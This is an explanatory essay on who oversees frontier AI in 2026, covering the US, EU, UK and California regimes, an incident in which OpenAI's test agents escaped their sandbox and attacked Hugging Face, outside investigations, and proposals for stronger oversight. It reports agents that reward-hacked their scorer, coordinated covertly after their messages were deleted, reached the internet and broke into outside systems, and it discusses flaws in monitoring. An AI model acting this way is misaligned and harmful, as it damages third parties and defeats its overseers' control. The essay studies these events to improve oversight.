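| Developers' boards and safety teams | Nearly everything in their own company | Yes | Yes, mostly under the company's own policies |
| US government | Models that companies submit (voluntary), and security incidents (it has demanded reports since October 2026) | Yes, mostly by informal request | Yes. It suspended two models in June 2026 under export law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies submit (voluntary) | No, it only advises | No |
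| EU AI Office | Documents and models, by law | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, but only in the EU market |
| US states, mainly California | Safety policies and serious incidents, under a 2025 law | Some, through agreements with OpenAI in 2025 | Not directly, but they can sue |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Whatever each company agrees to show them (voluntary) | No | No, but they can publish findings |

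The US government's position is the hardest to classify. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser, argued that the programme was really a licensing system. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. According to the essay, nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Officials had also dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him. The government could therefore block a model but had few experts to advise it on when to do so. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval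 before release as the administration's approach in practice.

The EU AI Office has clearer legal powers. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover the internal-only research model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, Frances Kelsey could stop the sale of thalidomide but not its trials.

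California's law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. California also sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can dispute that number in court, and a lawsuit usually begins only after something has gone wrong.

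### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing new models as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step. The agents worked in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave in August. In May some agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software library, and on 26 May agents used the library to reach the internet. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team noticed, but OpenAI let the tests continue.

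On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted their messages and fixed the flaw they had used. Four days later the agents began building a new message board, as Shivam describes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the attackers had used them. OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign more than six weeks before the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI has admitted that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

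More people watching might not have helped much, because somebody had already noticed the problem. Suppose an overseer has a 70% chance of noticing a problem, and managers who hear about it have a 20% chance of stopping the test (both figures are invented). The managers then stop the test 14% of the time. If three independent overseers report to the same managers, at least one notices 97% of the time, but the managers still stop the test only about 19% of the time. If each of the three can order a stop, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so after noticing the problem, at least one stops the test about 36% of the time. A single overseer who always stopped the test after noticing a problem would stop it 70% of the time.

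#### What the outside investigators added

After the attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report, which explained how the agents had escaped and how the company would improve its security. The outside investigators concentrated on how the agents had worked together and why.

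They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the activity against Hugging Face. One agent had given out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Many agents believed that their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their answers. The attack grew out of that effort and was not their original aim. If OpenAI only closes the route used in this attack, agents will still have a reason to look for another.

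The investigators did not have time to read all the records by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting they were "not confident we would have detected it" if the model had lied.

A separate exercise gives better evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the researchers had not checked the fixes. Two people found these flaws in three weeks, so another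 overseer would probably still have been useful.

But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

### Did several developers share one weakness?

Other companies' models broke out of tests too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models targeted never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

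Similar failures at several companies could have a common cause, such as a shared contractor. Irregular, a security company, has built cybersecurity tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in setting up those tests could expose both developers at once. But a contractor's mistake would not explain the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped through software that OpenAI ran on its own network. Sharing a contractor doesn't prove that the contractor caused the other breaches either. For each one, investigators would need to know who built the test environment and who left it connected to the internet.

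Shared habits may explain more. Developers switch off some safeguards during cybersecurity tests to find out what a model can do, and rely on isolation to contain it. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If a model escaped from isolation in 5% of tests and a separate monitoring system missed 10% of those escapes, the model would escape unnoticed in 0.5% of tests, compared with 5% without monitoring. OpenAI now says the controls it uses to prevent, detect and limit attacks must be independent of one another.

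The models' training could also be a shared cause. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, as a common problem in training and testing. If several developers reward their models mainly for high scores, they may all produce models that look for ways around a test.

These breaches are evidence that developers share weaknesses, but not necessarily that overseers do. They would show that several overseers had failed together only if several had inspected and approved the test environments. Outside evaluators should still take the breaches as a warning, because they also have to test dangerous abilities without letting a model escape.

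### The British access dispute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

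On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

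In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official explained that the companies were American and that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable, since a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before people have fixed them. The official also said the government had followed this policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. American officials may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

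It is uncertain how much the institute missed. It did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch, nor, reportedly, the models of 22 September. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied, according to NDTV Profit, that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

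There is no evidence that the missing tests let a catastrophically dangerous model through. But the dispute shows that the British institute was not fully independent of the American government. American officials could prevent a second opinion just by asking the companies to withhold a model from the institute. They also wanted to review the newest models first, and a second opinion is most valuable for those models.

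The institute could not delay the releases until it had tested the models, whereas EASA could keep the 737 MAX out of European airspace while it ran its own tests. Parliament could give the institute a similar power over sales in Britain, but a national ban would not protect people there from a system that could kill everyone.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The four groups OpenAI admitted in November have considerably less access than that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read staff conversations on Slack, the company's internal messaging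 system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction still matters because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. In the Hugging Face case, an evaluator free to talk to staff in late May might have heard about the first escape.

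Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

The four groups do not all check the same thing:

- Apollo looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and asks whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
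- METR studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire examines the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

METR and Apollo both look for misbehaviour in training, but other problems may have only one group working on them. OpenAI sets the broad limits of each assignment, though METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it studies.

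Two events raise doubts about the evaluators' independence. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. His role does not establish why he was fired, but the firing could make other employees more reluctant to speak to evaluators. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

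METR has a different problem because many companies and governments use it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and gives technical support to the EU AI Office. This lets METR compare companies and spread good methods, but everyone who relies on those methods could miss the same problems.

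An evaluator that cannot block a release can still influence people who can. In November, METR published a report on how AI is speeding up AI research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it one of the three big stories of the week. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic had increased fears of a catastrophe, and described growing calls in Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors.

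### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Each company promised to control its models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method.

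The administration has since set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for internal controls are also due.

Under the accord, each of the six companies would have an internal team that it employs, an auditor that it hires, and a board committee. Together these could be counted as 18 overseers, but each would examine only one company, so no model would need the approval of all 18.

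The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, found little in the accord that companies had not already promised. Its *AISN #83* suggests that the most important part may be a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to control the pace of development together, but has said they would need an antitrust exemption. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Companies could use such meetings to agree to wait for better safeguards, which could make everyone safer, but they could also use them to protect their profits.

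#### Reporting and approval

Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to CNA. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC three days later that the government would not "just sit around" and wait for companies to report on their own work. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A reporting rule would have helped in May only if OpenAI had thought the agents' first escape was worth reporting.

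Congress is considering stronger rules. Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
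| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

None of the bills would override stricter state laws. In November a report for California's governor recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and limit recursive self-improvement. If Congress and California both acted, either government could stop a dangerous system without waiting for the other.

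The SAFE AI Act may come too late, since most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency powers to halt a system would come much sooner. Trump could also veto any bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

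### The call for an international institution

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for stronger control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so governments with very different political systems could agree on the text.

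The leaders called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. They did not propose giving it the power to stop a model, so each government would still decide how to respond to a danger.

The United States and China, which have the strongest developers, did not sign. In May they agreed to hold their own talks on AI safety, which could help them warn each other about an accident but would not give either government power over the other's models. Britain did not sign either. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants it to be an "honest broker" and help write a single set of global standards. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that AI will be the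 main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. After the access dispute, other governments may wonder how far Britain could challenge Washington.

### Objections to stronger oversight

Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Kupor objected on more practical grounds that rival countries would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. This is a serious objection to a national pause. It is a weaker objection to letting a second government test a model, because the second test need not delay the release if both governments test at the same time. It doesn't apply to an agreement that slows developers in every country, provided inspectors can detect cheating.

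Some scientists doubt that the danger of extinction justifies any new institutions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who used to lead AI research at Meta, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2023 he accused the heads of leading AI companies of using fears about AI to seek rules that would hurt their competitors. If he is right about the technology, the harm overseers cause by delaying useful systems could outweigh the benefit of preventing an unlikely catastrophe.

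The Hugging Face attack does not settle this dispute. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but that is a personal judgement. The agents could break into a company, but they were still a long way from being able to kill everyone. They didn't need human-level intelligence to break in, though, so even people who agree with LeCun have a reason to want better oversight of cybersecurity tests.

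### How many incidents do overseers miss?

The events of 2026 are not a fair test of one overseer against several. Nobody can compare OpenAI with an otherwise identical company that had more overseers. When outsiders arrived after the attack, OpenAI was also improving its security, so a fall in incidents would not show which change had worked. The public also mostly knows about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

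Better incident records could help. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. In May it published a study of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. California's lawsuit refers to 80 incidents at OpenAI. The two counts are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and may include different kinds of events.

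If two overseers separately searched the same records, using the same definition of an incident, they could estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose one finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. If their searches are independent and all incidents are equally easy to find, the total is about 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they have found 80 different incidents, so both have missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

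Shared blind spots would make the estimate too low, because both overseers would tend to find the same easy cases. Each record should therefore also include who noticed the incident first, how they noticed, and whether they had the power to stop it. In the Hugging Face case, those details are more informative than the number of people watching.
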